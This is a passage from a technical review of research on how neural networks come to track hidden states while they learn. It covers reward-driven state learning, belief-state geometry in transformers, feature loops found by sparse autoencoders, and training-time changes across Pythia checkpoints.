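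This can't be the whole explanation, because 16 is a power of a single prime. The theorem gives it a width that grows with 16, more than for 11 or 13, yet it was easier than either. It may have been easier because a counter modulo 16 contains coarser counters modulo 2, 4 and 8, which a network could learn one after another. A counter modulo a prime contains no coarser automaton except the trivial one-state automaton. If this is the reason, the coarser counters would play the same role as parity in the permutation task. Nobody has tested this, but a simple test would be to probe for the coarser counts during training.

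Tsilivis and colleagues did not use patching, so the mechanism inside their networks is uncertain. It cannot be plain doubling in every case, because four layers of doubling cover only 16 moves and some four-layer networks succeeded on 25. For counters, where order does not matter, a network could add up the inputs.

### Learning a state from reward alone

A final answer specifies which state is correct, but in reinforcement learning a network tries actions and receives only a reward, which may carry much less information. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) tested whether reward alone is enough to teach a network to track state, mostly using a gated recurrent network (GRU) rather than a transformer.

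The network plays a game on a finite automaton whose state it does not observe. At each step, a symbol moves the automaton to its next state. The network chooses the symbol half the time on average, and otherwise the symbol is random. The network observes every symbol, so it could in principle compute the state. It receives a reward of 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state and 0 if not. Training games last 4 to 32 steps.

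Because the automaton is known, Allchin could calculate the best possible success rate. Let $V(q, r)$ be the chance of winning from state $q$ with $r$ steps left under perfect play, and let $c$ be the probability that the network controls a step. Then

$$V(q, r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1) + (1-c)\,\mathrm{avg}_a V(\delta(q,a), r-1),$$

where $V(q, 0)$ is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the rest. For parity with $c = 0.5$, perfect play wins 75% of the time. If the network controls the last step it can always make the parity even, and if it doesn't, the result is a coin toss. Random play wins half the time, so its score relative to perfect play is $0.5/0.75$, or about 0.67.

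Allchin also trained a linear probe to read the automaton's state from the network's activations, and measured how much its accuracy exceeded that of always guessing the most common state. With direct supervision, the same kind of GRU learned to output the state perfectly, even on strings four times as long as those in training. A low probe score after reinforcement learning therefore means that the network failed to learn to track the state, even though it had the capacity to do so.

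The main comparison tested two learning algorithms, each with two ways of assigning credit. The algorithms were A2C, which is simple, and PPO, a stronger one that reuses each batch of games for several limited updates. One way of assigning credit gave every action in a game the full final reward, and the other gave less to earlier actions. The second task was to make the string, read as a binary number, divisible by 3. Random play scores about 0.48 on this task. The results are averages over five seeds.

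| Algorithm and credit | Parity: reward | Parity: probe gain | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C, full | 0.66 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| A2C, shrinking | 0.65 | 0.02 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| PPO, full | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| PPO, shrinking | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.21 |

With A2C and full credit, the networks performed no better than chance, and the probe could recover almost nothing about the state. Five times as much training fixed this for divisibility by 3, where reward and probe accuracy rose together, but performance on parity stayed at chance. PPO did better on both tasks, although the results varied a lot between seeds. Whether a network learns to track the state can therefore depend on the algorithm and the length of training, even when the reward is the same.

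Allchin then looked for a property of the automaton that would predict failure before training. In a *permutation automaton*, no symbol sends two different states to the same next state. Parity is a permutation automaton, and so are the machines that track arrangements of objects. A machine that only remembers the last symbol is not, because each symbol sends every state to the same next state. Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five networks on each with PPO. Networks failed the state test on an automaton if the probe's average accuracy was less than halfway from guessing to perfect. They failed on 86 of the 103 permutation automata and on 20 of the 50 others. The pattern held for a range of thresholds and for a more flexible probe.

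The proposed explanation is that the reward carries almost no information about the early state, even though that state affects the final one. In a parity game, a random symbol at any later step makes even and odd equally likely, so the network's earlier choice no longer affects its chance of winning. If the network does not yet react to what it sees, the choice matters only when the network controls every remaining step. With ten steps left, the probability of that is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand.

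Allchin acknowledges that this argument describes how hard it is to start learning and does not prove that learning must fail. The argument does not apply to a network that responds to later symbols, and the networks did learn divisibility by 3, which is also a permutation automaton. It also does not explain most of the 20 failures among the other automata.

Networks rarely earned a high reward through a shortcut that didn't track the state. Of the 106 automata on which networks failed the state test, only two had an average reward of at least 0.85 relative to perfect play. The reverse also happened on a task that required the string to end in 1000, where the probe read the state well but the reward was only 0.41.

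Occasional hints about the state made a large difference. On divisibility by 5, Allchin added an extra observation that showed the true state 10% of the time and a random symbol otherwise, and trained the network to predict this observation. The reward reached 0.93 and the probe gain 0.47, about as high as when the network trained directly on the true state. When the network received the hints but wasn't trained to predict them, the reward was 0.90 and the probe gain 0.38. When the extra observation was pure noise, the probe gain was 0.14.

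Occasional hints about the current arrangement may not be enough for every architecture to learn to compose permutations. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) turned the task into computer code in which variables change places and occasional print statements reveal their values. Linear recurrent networks that can track state learned the task by predicting the next token, but transformers failed. Li and colleagues' transformers had learned to compose permutations when given the correct arrangement after every move.

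## Belief states: predicting the structure from the task alone

It may be possible to predict much of a trained network's structure from the task, without following its training. A recurrent network that makes no mistakes must represent inequivalent input histories differently, for the same reason that a correct automaton must, regardless of how gradient descent reached its final weights.

A version of the argument also covers random data and imperfect predictors. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, reduces prediction to betting. For example, an agent might bet for or against an event that has probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. An agent that always bets the wrong way succeeds 20% of the time instead of 80%, so its *regret*, the fraction of the best possible success rate that it loses, is 0.75. If the agent's memory is the same after both histories, it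 must bet "for" with the same probability $q$ each time. It bets the wrong way with probability $1-q$ after the first history and $q$ after the second, so its average regret is 0.375 whatever $q$ is. An agent with lower average regret must have a memory that differs between the two histories. Nayebi proves general results of this kind, but they cover only the distinctions that the agent's tasks test.

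### Hidden Markov models and the belief update

A *hidden Markov model* is a random source whose states an observer cannot see. At each step it emits a symbol and moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. Each symbol $x$ has a matrix $T^{(x)}$, whose entry $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that a source in state $i$ emits $x$ and moves to state $j$.

An observer who knows these matrices can work out how likely each state is, given the symbols so far. This probability distribution is the *belief state*, written as a row vector $\eta$. After the symbol $x$, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

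$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing $x$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Take a source with two states, A and B. It emits a 1 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B, and then stays in its state with probability 0.9. Its matrices are

$$T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{(0)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.18 & 0.02 \\ 0.08 & 0.72 \end{pmatrix}.$$

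An observer who has seen no symbols starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$. After a 1, the numerator is $(0.37, 0.13)$, which adds up to 0.5, so the new belief is $(0.74, 0.26)$. After a second 1, the numerator is $(0.538, 0.106)$ and the belief is about $(0.84, 0.16)$. If the second symbol is a 0 instead, the belief is about $(0.43, 0.57)$. It doesn't return to $(0.5, 0.5)$ because the source may have changed state since it emitted the 1.

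The current belief and the next symbol determine the next belief, just as an automaton's state and input determine its next state. But this observer needs infinitely many beliefs, because each additional 1 raises the probability of A a little.

When the observer is always certain of the source's state, the beliefs reduce to automaton states. Suppose a source switches between *even* and *odd* whenever it emits a 1, which it does with probability 0.3 in *even* and 0.6 in *odd*. An observer who knows the source starts in *even* has the belief $(1, 0)$. A 1 changes the belief to $(0, 0.3)/0.3 = (0, 1)$, and a 0 after that leaves it at $(0, 1)$. The two beliefs and the updates between them match the states and transitions of the parity machine. If the source emitted 1s equally often in both states, parity would make no difference to any prediction, and a network could predict as well as possible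 without tracking it.

### Belief states in trained transformers

Belief states depend only on the data source, so a researcher can calculate them before training a network. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) used them to predict how a transformer would arrange its activations.

The first source, Mess3, has three hidden states and three symbols. It stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and then emits that state's symbol with probability 0.85. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about a different state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The second source, RRXOR, emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1, and repeats. An observer who joins midway doesn't know where each group of three begins. There are 36 possible beliefs, and several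 give the same prediction for the next symbol.

Shai and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next symbol in ten-symbol sequences. At each position, they recorded the *residual stream*, a vector of 64 numbers to which every layer adds its output. They then used linear regression to find the matrix $W$ and vector $c$ that bring $Wa + c$ closest to the correct belief, where $a$ is the vector of recorded activations.

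For Mess3, this map recovered the fractal from the last layer. When the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression sent every point to the middle of the triangle, so the map had not imposed the shape itself. For RRXOR, no single layer gave a good fit, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true beliefs with an $R^2$ of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match), but matched distances between next-symbol predictions with an $R^2$ of 0.31.

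RRXOR is a stronger test than Mess3 because the network kept distinctions in RRXOR that its next output did not need. In Mess3, a short calculation from the matrices gives a probability of about $0.114 + 0.659\,\eta_k$ that the next symbol is the one belonging to state $k$. The correct next-symbol probabilities therefore determine the whole belief, and a network that outputs them almost has to contain that information.

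The paper has much less evidence about training. Shai and colleagues repeated the Mess3 regression at a few checkpoints, and the fractal emerged gradually as the regression error fell. For both sources, lower prediction loss went with lower regression error. They included the checkpoints as a control, and these are enough to show that the geometry did not come from the architecture or the initial weights. But they compared each checkpoint only with the ideal beliefs, so the falling error cannot show whether the network passed through some other arrangement first.

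Farrugia-Roberts (2026), in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, followed the same process in far more detail, with 16 seeds, 10 million training steps and about 1,000 measurements for each tenfold increase in steps. Regression error and excess prediction loss both fell smoothly, roughly as power laws. Farrugia-Roberts presents the link between the two as a correlation and does not claim that better representations caused better predictions.

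### How attention changes the geometry

The belief update works through the symbols one at a time, whereas an attention layer adds up contributions from all positions at once. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what an observer could do under that limit. Each earlier symbol $z_s$ corrects the starting belief as if it were the only evidence, and the corrections are added:

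$$\pi + \sum_{s=1}^{d} \left[\Pr(S_d \mid z_s) - \pi\right].$$

Here $\pi$ is the belief before any symbols and $S_d$ is the hidden state after $d$ symbols.

In the two-state example, a 1 raises the probability of A by 0.24 when it is the latest symbol, and by 0.8 times as much for each step further back. Adding these corrections counts the same evidence too often:

| History | Correct probability of A | Sum of separate corrections |
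|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| 11 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 111 | 0.86 | 1.09 |

The last sum is not a probability, so a later stage has to correct the result. Piotrowski and colleagues found these two stages in one-layer transformers trained on versions of Mess3. After attention, the activations formed the fractal that the constrained formula predicts, which differs from the belief geometry. The MLP then warped this fractal into the belief geometry. The constrained formula fitted best when the symbols gave weak to moderate evidence about the state, and less well outside that range.

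It also predicted that one attention head would not be enough for some sources. If the source moves to each of the other two states with probability $x$, a symbol's influence is multiplied by $1 - 3x$ at each step. When $x$ is above 1/3, this factor is negative, because evidence for a state now is evidence against it one step later. A single head can't reproduce this change of sign because attention weights can't be negative. Transformers with one head learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse, while those with two succeeded by using the heads to make contributions of opposite sign.

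This is a lot to predict from the task and the architecture, but the intermediate geometry occurs between two layers of a finished network rather than between two stages of training. Piotrowski and colleagues leave open why gradient descent finds these circuits. Their formula also doesn't suit every source. In RRXOR, no single earlier symbol carries any information about the next one, so adding up a separate correction for each earlier symbol can't produce a useful prediction.

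### What good prediction leaves open

Accurate prediction requires a network to keep inequivalent histories separate, but it doesn't require the network to merge equivalent ones. Van Rossem and Saxe's parity networks were correct on strings of 10,000 symbols and still had many redundant states. A growing tree of states that never collapsed would also allow correct prediction on short strings, so the mergers need some other explanation.

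The argument is also weaker for transformers, because later positions can attend directly to earlier ones. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem about recurrent networks has much less obvious implications for transformers, and they present belief geometry in transformers as a hypothesis that their experiments support.

Two networks that hold the same information may arrange it differently. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares transformers and recurrent networks that predict random walks on a grid, where each walk must reach a fixed endpoint by its 20th step. The walker's position and the time are enough for perfect prediction, and both kinds of network reached the best possible loss. In the transformers, three simple coordinates for position and time accounted for 86% to 99% of the variation in activations just after attention.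 Linear probes could recover the same coordinates from the recurrent networks, but they were mixed with much other variation.

The optimum also doesn't determine what a network learns on the way to it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent random sources and gave each combination of their outputs its own token. Tracking every joint possibility takes 242 dimensions, while tracking each source separately takes 10. Separate tracking loses no information as long as the sources stay independent given the tokens. The researchers then broke this condition by replacing some tokens with random ones. Each token is then informative about either all five sources or none, so an ideal observer's beliefs about the sources become correlated, and keeping a separate belief for each source loses that correlation.

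At every noise level, the transformers' representations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. With heavier noise, they later expanded and recovered some of what the simpler representation had left out. The theory of optimal prediction identifies the better representation, but it doesn't predict that training reaches a worse one first. The count includes only the dimensions needed for 95% of the variation, so some correlations may have been present earlier in small components. The permutation models similarly learned parity, a coarse solution, before replacing it with the full arrangement.

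Real networks may also never reach the optimum. Farrugia-Roberts continued one run to 100 million steps, and the regression error fell, then rose and began to level off. A finite transformer can't represent the exact beliefs for Mess3, so the network may have passed close to the ideal arrangement on its way to a different one that it could represent. A toy model of this idea predicted the levelling off before it appeared, but didn't match the measured curve in detail.

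Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, tested a network much further from the optimum. A language model generated ordinary text while Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions, with the active direction moving step by step around a ring. A 110-million-parameter transformer trained on this text partly encoded the correct belief, with an $R^2$ of 0.49. The best guess based on its activations was the active direction 58% of the time, against 76% for an ideal observer. A second network, trained on text in which the direction jumped at random among the eight, still reached an $R^2$ of 0.41 on the ring text. Most of the fit therefore did not depend on learning the ring, and one could not have predicted from optimality alone which part of the belief a network learns first.

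Accurate prediction within the training range also doesn't guarantee accuracy outside it. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), a small transformer trained on hidden Markov model sequences of 20 symbols matched the ideal observer's uncertainty almost exactly up to that length, but its errors grew steadily on sequences of 30 and 50 symbols.

### Explaining the linear form

Linear regression could have failed even if the networks held all the right information. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves RRXOR perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. They therefore treat the linear form as an empirical finding about what gradient descent produces, so why it arises is a question about learning dynamics.

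*How are linear representations learned?* (Yang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) answers a simpler version of that question exactly. The data have two binary concepts, shape and colour. Subtracting the average hidden vector for red circles from the average for red squares gives a direction for shape, and doing the same for blue objects gives a second direction. The cosine between them, $\alpha$, is 1 when the two directions are the same. A classifier that learns shape from red objects then transfers well to blue ones.

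The network has two layers and no nonlinearity. With suitably symmetric data, $\alpha$ depends on two numbers, the strength $\lambda_S$ with which the hidden vectors encode shape and the strength $\lambda_{SC}$ with which they encode the interaction of shape and colour:

$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda_S - \lambda_{SC}}{\lambda_S + \lambda_{SC}}.$$

During training each strength follows its own equation,

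$$\frac{d\lambda}{dt} = \frac{2\gamma\,\lambda\,\lambda^{x}\lambda^{y}}{(1+\gamma\lambda)^2},$$

where $\lambda^x$ and $\lambda^y$ measure how strongly the inputs and the targets contain the same feature, and a larger $\gamma$ means a weaker penalty on the output weights. While $\lambda$ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate set by $\lambda^x\lambda^y$. If shape has the larger product, it pulls far ahead of the interaction, and $\alpha$ approaches 1. Once $\gamma\lambda$ is large, growth slows to the square root of time and the interaction partly catches up. The final value is

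$$\alpha_\infty = \frac{1-\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}}{1+\sqrt{\nu_x\nu_y}},$$

where $\nu_x$ and $\nu_y$ are the strengths of the interaction relative to shape in the inputs and the targets. With $\nu_x = 0.5$ and $\nu_y = 0.08$, for example, $\alpha$ ends at about 0.67.

The smaller the initial weights, the closer $\alpha$ comes to 1 before it falls, and the longer it stays there. If training stopped during that period, the network would look perfectly linear, although further training would make it less so. With large initial weights, $\alpha$ never rises above its final value.

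Gradient descent determines that final value through the rates at which the two strengths grow, which set the ratio between them. The loss alone does not determine it, because in this model the errors due to shape and to the interaction both vanish as the strengths grow without limit, whatever their ratio. The geometry at the end of training can therefore be predicted from the data, but only by working out the learning dynamics.

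Yang and colleagues also trained small convolutional networks on images of coloured shapes, with 20 seeds. As predicted, larger initial weights lowered the highest $\alpha$ reached, and deeper networks ended with a higher $\alpha$. In their analysis of ReLU networks, the final geometry depends more on the inputs and less on the targets than in the linear theory.

The theory is still far from explaining belief states. Its exact solutions require a linear network, two binary concepts, symmetric data and output weights that are always optimal for the current hidden vectors. Its inputs are single objects, so the network has no history to summarise and no belief to update. Linearity in the theory means only that one concept keeps its direction when another changes, while in the transformer experiments it means that a linear map can recover a whole probability distribution. To explain the fractal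 in Mess3, a similar theory would have to describe how weights that process every symbol in a sequence change during training, and show why gradient descent favours a linear arrangement of beliefs over the nonlinear one in the hand-built network.

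## Language models trained on text

In most of the experiments so far, researchers knew the correct states before training began. Nobody can write down the minimal automaton for ordinary text, so researchers studying language models look for smaller structures, either groups of components that behave like an automaton or states that one particular task requires.

Models trained on text track states to some extent. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) tested two models with 7 billion parameters and no special training for the task. They reached only about 90% accuracy with the best of six ways of writing the problems. Their accuracy fell on longer sequences, even at lengths that occurred in their pretraining data.

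### Loops through generated text

At the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, described small systems resembling finite automata in a one-layer transformer trained on ordinary text. They first broke up the activations of its 512 neurons into *features*, which are directions in activation space that each respond, ideally, to one recognisable thing. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learned a dictionary of directions $d_i$ and approximated each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few of them:

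$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$. A feature becomes active on certain *tokens* (the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input and produces as output) and makes certain next tokens more likely.

Computer code often contains names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE. Bricken and colleagues found one feature that is active on words in capitals and another that is active on underscores. If each word is a single token, the two features alternate as the model writes the name.

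| Latest token | Active feature | Next tokens it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| ARRAY | capitals | underscore |
| _ | underscore | words in capitals |
| MAX | capitals | underscore |
| _ | underscore | words in capitals |
| VALUE | capitals | underscore |

The two features act as two states, but they are connected through the text, not inside the model. In a one-layer transformer, the neurons come after the only attention step, so a feature at one position can affect later positions only through the token the model writes. If the model writes a space instead of an underscore, the loop ends. When the model reads a name that a programmer wrote, the same features become active in turn, but the programmer's text determines the sequence.

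Another system of features groups tokens by what can follow them, much as a minimal automaton groups histories. Common Chinese characters are single tokens, while many rarer ones are split into two. After a complete character or the second part of a split one, the text can continue with another complete character or the first part of a split one. Bricken and colleagues found one feature that is active after either a complete character or a second part, and another that is active after a first part, when only a second part can follow.

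The number of states depends on the size of the dictionary. With 512 features, a single feature covers base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. This feature makes more base64 likely, so it forms a loop by itself. With 4,096 features, it splits into three features, one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits and one for strings that encode readable text. Giles and colleagues had the same problem, since dividing their grid more finely gave more states.

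Bricken and colleagues point out that the model did not learn these features to work together. In pretraining, a model predicts the next token of text that people wrote, so the loss never depends on which features its own tokens would later activate. Each feature can form because it improves prediction by itself, and the loop exists because the text has that pattern. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model learns from text it has generated. Bricken and colleagues suggest that features in such a model might adapt to one another through the tokens they produce.

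### The Lifted State Hypothesis

Park and Choi (2026), in *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, make a more general proposal about which inputs a language model treats as the same case. They start from a definition close to that of equivalent histories. Two inputs belong to the same type if the model behaviour being studied is the same for both in every context considered. If the contexts are all possible continuations and the behaviour is accepting or rejecting a string, the types are the states of a minimal automaton. However, the types depend on what the model does, not on what the task requires, so a model can have the wrong types.

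The hypothesis is that a model handles the members of a type by reusing one internal component, a *lifted state*. Each state $k$ has a filter $z_k$, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a value $\phi_k$, which it adds to the representation:

$$h = \sum_k a_k \phi_k + r, \qquad a_k = \sigma(z_k \cdot q).$$

Here $q$ represents the input together with its context, $\sigma$ is an increasing function and $r$ is everything else. Suppose two inputs activate a state with strengths 0.9 and 0.8. If training changes the state's value by $\Delta$, the inputs' representations move by $0.9\Delta$ and $0.8\Delta$, so it is hard to change the model's answer for only one of them. To separate the inputs, training has to change what activates the state, add another state or compensate elsewhere.

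Park and Choi tested this with whole numbers up to 1,000, leaving out those divisible by more than one of 2, 3 and 5. In the first stage, models learned to label multiples of 2 and 5 positive and multiples of 3 negative, with no multiples of 4 in the training data. In the second stage, they learned to label multiples of 4 negative while also training on the earlier groups again. The models came from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families and had between 4 billion and 32 billion parameters.

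After the first stage, the models generally labelled multiples of 4 positive, as the rule for even numbers implies. In the second stage they quickly learned the exception, but accuracy on the other even numbers fell and only partly recovered. Accuracy on multiples of 5 usually fell less, although they were also labelled positive. The pattern was similar when the examples appeared in the prompt and the weights did not change.

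This fits the hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that the learner relies on how similar two numbers look. Once the overlapping numbers are removed, every multiple of 5 in the test ends in 5, while the multiples of 4 and the other even numbers both end in 2, 4, 6 or 8, so such a learner would also confuse the even groups most. The hypothesis is also hard to refute from behaviour because the term $r$ can account for whatever the states don't explain.

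Park and Choi acknowledge that their evidence is behavioural and does not identify any lifted state inside a model. They claim only that models resemble automata in function. A model may reuse a computation for equivalent inputs, as an automaton reuses a state, without containing a separate set of exact states. Their second stage does require a type to split in two, but the accuracy curves can't show whether anything inside the model split.

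### Matching features across checkpoints

Researchers have followed single features through training in much more detail. If they trained a separate sparse autoencoder on each checkpoint, feature 12 in one dictionary would have no particular relation to feature 12 in the next. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this with a *crosscoder*, which learns one set of features for all the checkpoints together. For a token $x$, let $a^\theta(x)$ be the activation vector at checkpoint $\theta$. The crosscoder computes

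$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}\, a^\theta(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^\theta(x) = W^\theta_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b^\theta.$$

It combines the activations from every checkpoint into one list of feature strengths, $f(x)$, then uses separate weights to reconstruct each checkpoint's activations from that list. Each feature therefore has one direction per checkpoint. Training penalises a feature's strength multiplied by the length of its direction, so the length shrinks towards zero at checkpoints where the feature isn't useful. Ge and colleagues take the length as a measure of how fully the feature has formed. As a check, they trained probes to detect when features were active, and the probes made fewer errors at checkpoints where the length was greater.

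The study used 32 checkpoints from each of two models in the public Pythia family, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features existed in the random initial network and gradually faded. Most others began to form around training step 1,000 of 143,000. In the smaller model, most features also turned sharply at about that time, to a direction nearly perpendicular to their earlier one. After that they turned slowly, and most features that formed lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

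Ge and colleagues divide pretraining into a statistical stage and a feature-learning stage. In the first stage, the model's predictions quickly approached the frequencies of single tokens and of pairs of adjacent tokens. The loss came close to the lowest value possible for predictions based only on those frequencies.

Besides the new features, their evidence for the second stage is a measure of how much room the features have. A feature scores 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and 1/2 if one other feature of equal length shares its direction. The total score fell and then rose around the turning point, which they interpret as the old features being compressed to make room for new ones.

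The first stage already involves very simple automaton states, because a model that predicts from the latest token alone uses that token as its state. The alternation between the two parts of a split Chinese character may need little more than the latest token, so it could appear before step 1,000. The loop for ARRAY_MAX_VALUE needs more context, since underscores also occur in lower-case names, so it may appear later, but nobody has checked either prediction.

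The number of stages also depends on the measurement. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) measured how activations spread across directions and found three phases.

Crosscoders can obscure state mergers. Because a feature has one strength for all checkpoints, the set of inputs that activate it can hardly change during training. Suppose a model first had separate features for complete Chinese characters and for the second parts of characters, and later used one feature for both. The crosscoder might show two features fading while a third grew, or two features whose directions converged. A researcher who looked only at the lengths of the feature vectors could easily miss the merger.

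Ge and colleagues also connected features to behaviour. On sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared first during training, and features marking the end of the intervening phrase appeared later. Removing a few tens of the most important features disrupted the model's choice of verb. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) similarly traced when individual features become causally important for a task. Neither study examined loops through generated text.

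Such a loop also needs the model's output weights, which turn a feature into a change in token probabilities. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Read Out* that these weights develop on their own schedule. After "The keys to the cabinet", a Pythia model at step 1,000 gave "is" a higher probability than "are". Applying the final checkpoint's output weights to the same hidden vector made "are" more likely. In small models trained from scratch, raising only the learning rate of the output weights made the correct answers appear earlier in training, with little effect on the final loss. A feature may therefore respond to the right tokens some time before it makes the right next tokens likely, and the loop is incomplete until it does.

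### Contraction between layers

Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, followed a different kind of change, in how activity develops from layer to layer. They ran 96 long documents through each model and reduced every document, at every layer, to two numbers:

$$u = \frac{|\delta|^2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr} C^2}}, \qquad d_C = \frac{(\operatorname{tr} C)^2}{\operatorname{tr} C^2}.$$

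The vector $\delta$ runs from the average activation of the other documents to the average for this one, and the matrix $C$ describes how activations vary within the document. A large $u$ means the document is easy to tell from the others. If the variation is spread evenly over $k$ directions, $d_C = k$.

A document thus traces a path on a plane as it passes through the layers. In eight trained models, the paths all entered the same small region and stayed there, while in most of 156 networks with random weights they drifted away from it. To describe the movement, Song and colleagues fitted

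$$v_{t+1} = \alpha v_t + F(x_t) + \eta_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the position at layer $t$ on logarithmic scales, $v_t$ is the latest step, $F$ is the average push at that position and $\eta_t$ is noise. From the fit they calculated whether nearby paths move together or apart.

Song and colleagues then repeated the measurements at 19 checkpoints of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer points inside the region jumped from almost zero to the great majority, and $\alpha$ dropped to nearly zero. The contraction rate went from about zero before this change to positive after it, without a jump. The researchers interpret the change as a phase transition.

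The contraction is weak. In the eight trained models, the estimated rate was 0.011 per layer, which would leave about 64% of a small gap after 40 layers. Both numbers stay the same if all of a document's activations are rotated together, so two documents can reach the same point on the plane with completely different activations. The contraction therefore does not mean that the documents' histories merge. In the trained models, $u$ rose with depth, so the documents became easier to tell apart.

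### The same ability at different times

Several of these changes fall within the first few thousand steps of Pythia's training.

| Change | Model size | Training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Paths enter the region of trained models | 1.4 billion | 256–512 |
| Output weights reorganise | 160 million to 6.9 billion | 512–1,600 |
| Most features change direction | 160 million | around 1,000 |
| Features for the previous token appear | 6.9 billion | about 1,000–5,000 |
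| Features for repeated sequences appear | 6.9 billion | mostly 10,000–100,000 |

The table does not establish a sequence of causes, because the dates come from models of different sizes and depend on what each study counted. They also come from a single model family. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that only Pythia had public checkpoints early enough to study induction heads, the attention heads that help a model continue a repeated sequence. The first OLMo checkpoint comes after 4 billion tokens of training.

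The timing can also vary between runs of the same model. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each. In one task, the model reads the digits from 1 to 9, then the digits from 1 to 8, and must continue with 9. They recorded the first checkpoint at which 9 was the model's most likely next token.

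Models of the same size learned this at very different points in training. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average. Within a run, the probability of the right answer usually stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. If ten runs each jump at a different time, their average rises gradually, so a smooth average curve doesn't show that the ability forms gradually in any single run.

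Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns of selected heads from the checkpoint just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. The earlier model could therefore do much of the remaining computation, but it didn't yet attend to the right places. They chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so the result probably looks somewhat stronger than it would on new prompts.

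They also intervened during training on artificial tasks. In one, every output bit was the parity of three bits out of 16, and the model had to discover which three. In ordinary training, the loss had long plateaus and sudden drops. When they biased attention towards the correct bits from the start, the model learned almost at once, which showed that the slow part was finding the right bits rather than computing their parity.

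### Feature systems that nobody has followed

No published study appears to follow a whole automaton-like system of features across the checkpoints of a model trained on text. The two closest studies each examined ten checkpoints. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared the sets of components that matter for several tasks in a model with 1 billion parameters. Different examples of a task shared many important components early in training and far fewer later. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) followed one mechanism for retrieving facts from a prompt. The mechanism's geometry had partly formed while the model was still guessing among four answers. Neither study examined a loop in which one feature's output token activates another feature.

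How the connections in such a loop form is untested. The ARRAY_MAX_VALUE system needs one feature that responds to capitals and makes underscores likely, and another that responds to underscores and makes capitals likely. Nobody has measured when these two responses and two effects develop in a single training run, or tested whether the formation of one feature affects the other. If Bricken and colleagues are right that pretraining doesn't fit the features to each other, preventing one from forming should leave the other forming at about the same time as it otherwise would. Their suggestion about reinforcement learning implies that when features do adapt to one another, preventing one from forming should affect when or whether the other forms.

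It is also unknown whether the groups form by merging or splitting. The feature that covers complete Chinese characters and second parts could have started as two features, or as a broader one that also responded to first parts. Li and colleagues could see parity come before the full arrangement in their permutation models because they knew the correct states, but in ordinary text the researcher has to choose which states to follow. Finding plausible transitions between those states would not be enough. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) recovered nearly the same transitions from an untrained transformer as from a trained one when the symbols gave clear evidence of the state.

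## What a study of formation would have to measure

Parity is a good task for comparing merging, saturation and bifurcation as accounts of formation. We know its two correct states in advance, and recurrent networks trained on it have shown both a collapsing tree of states and a sudden bifurcation. Those results come from different networks, though, so they don't show how the processes relate within a single training run.

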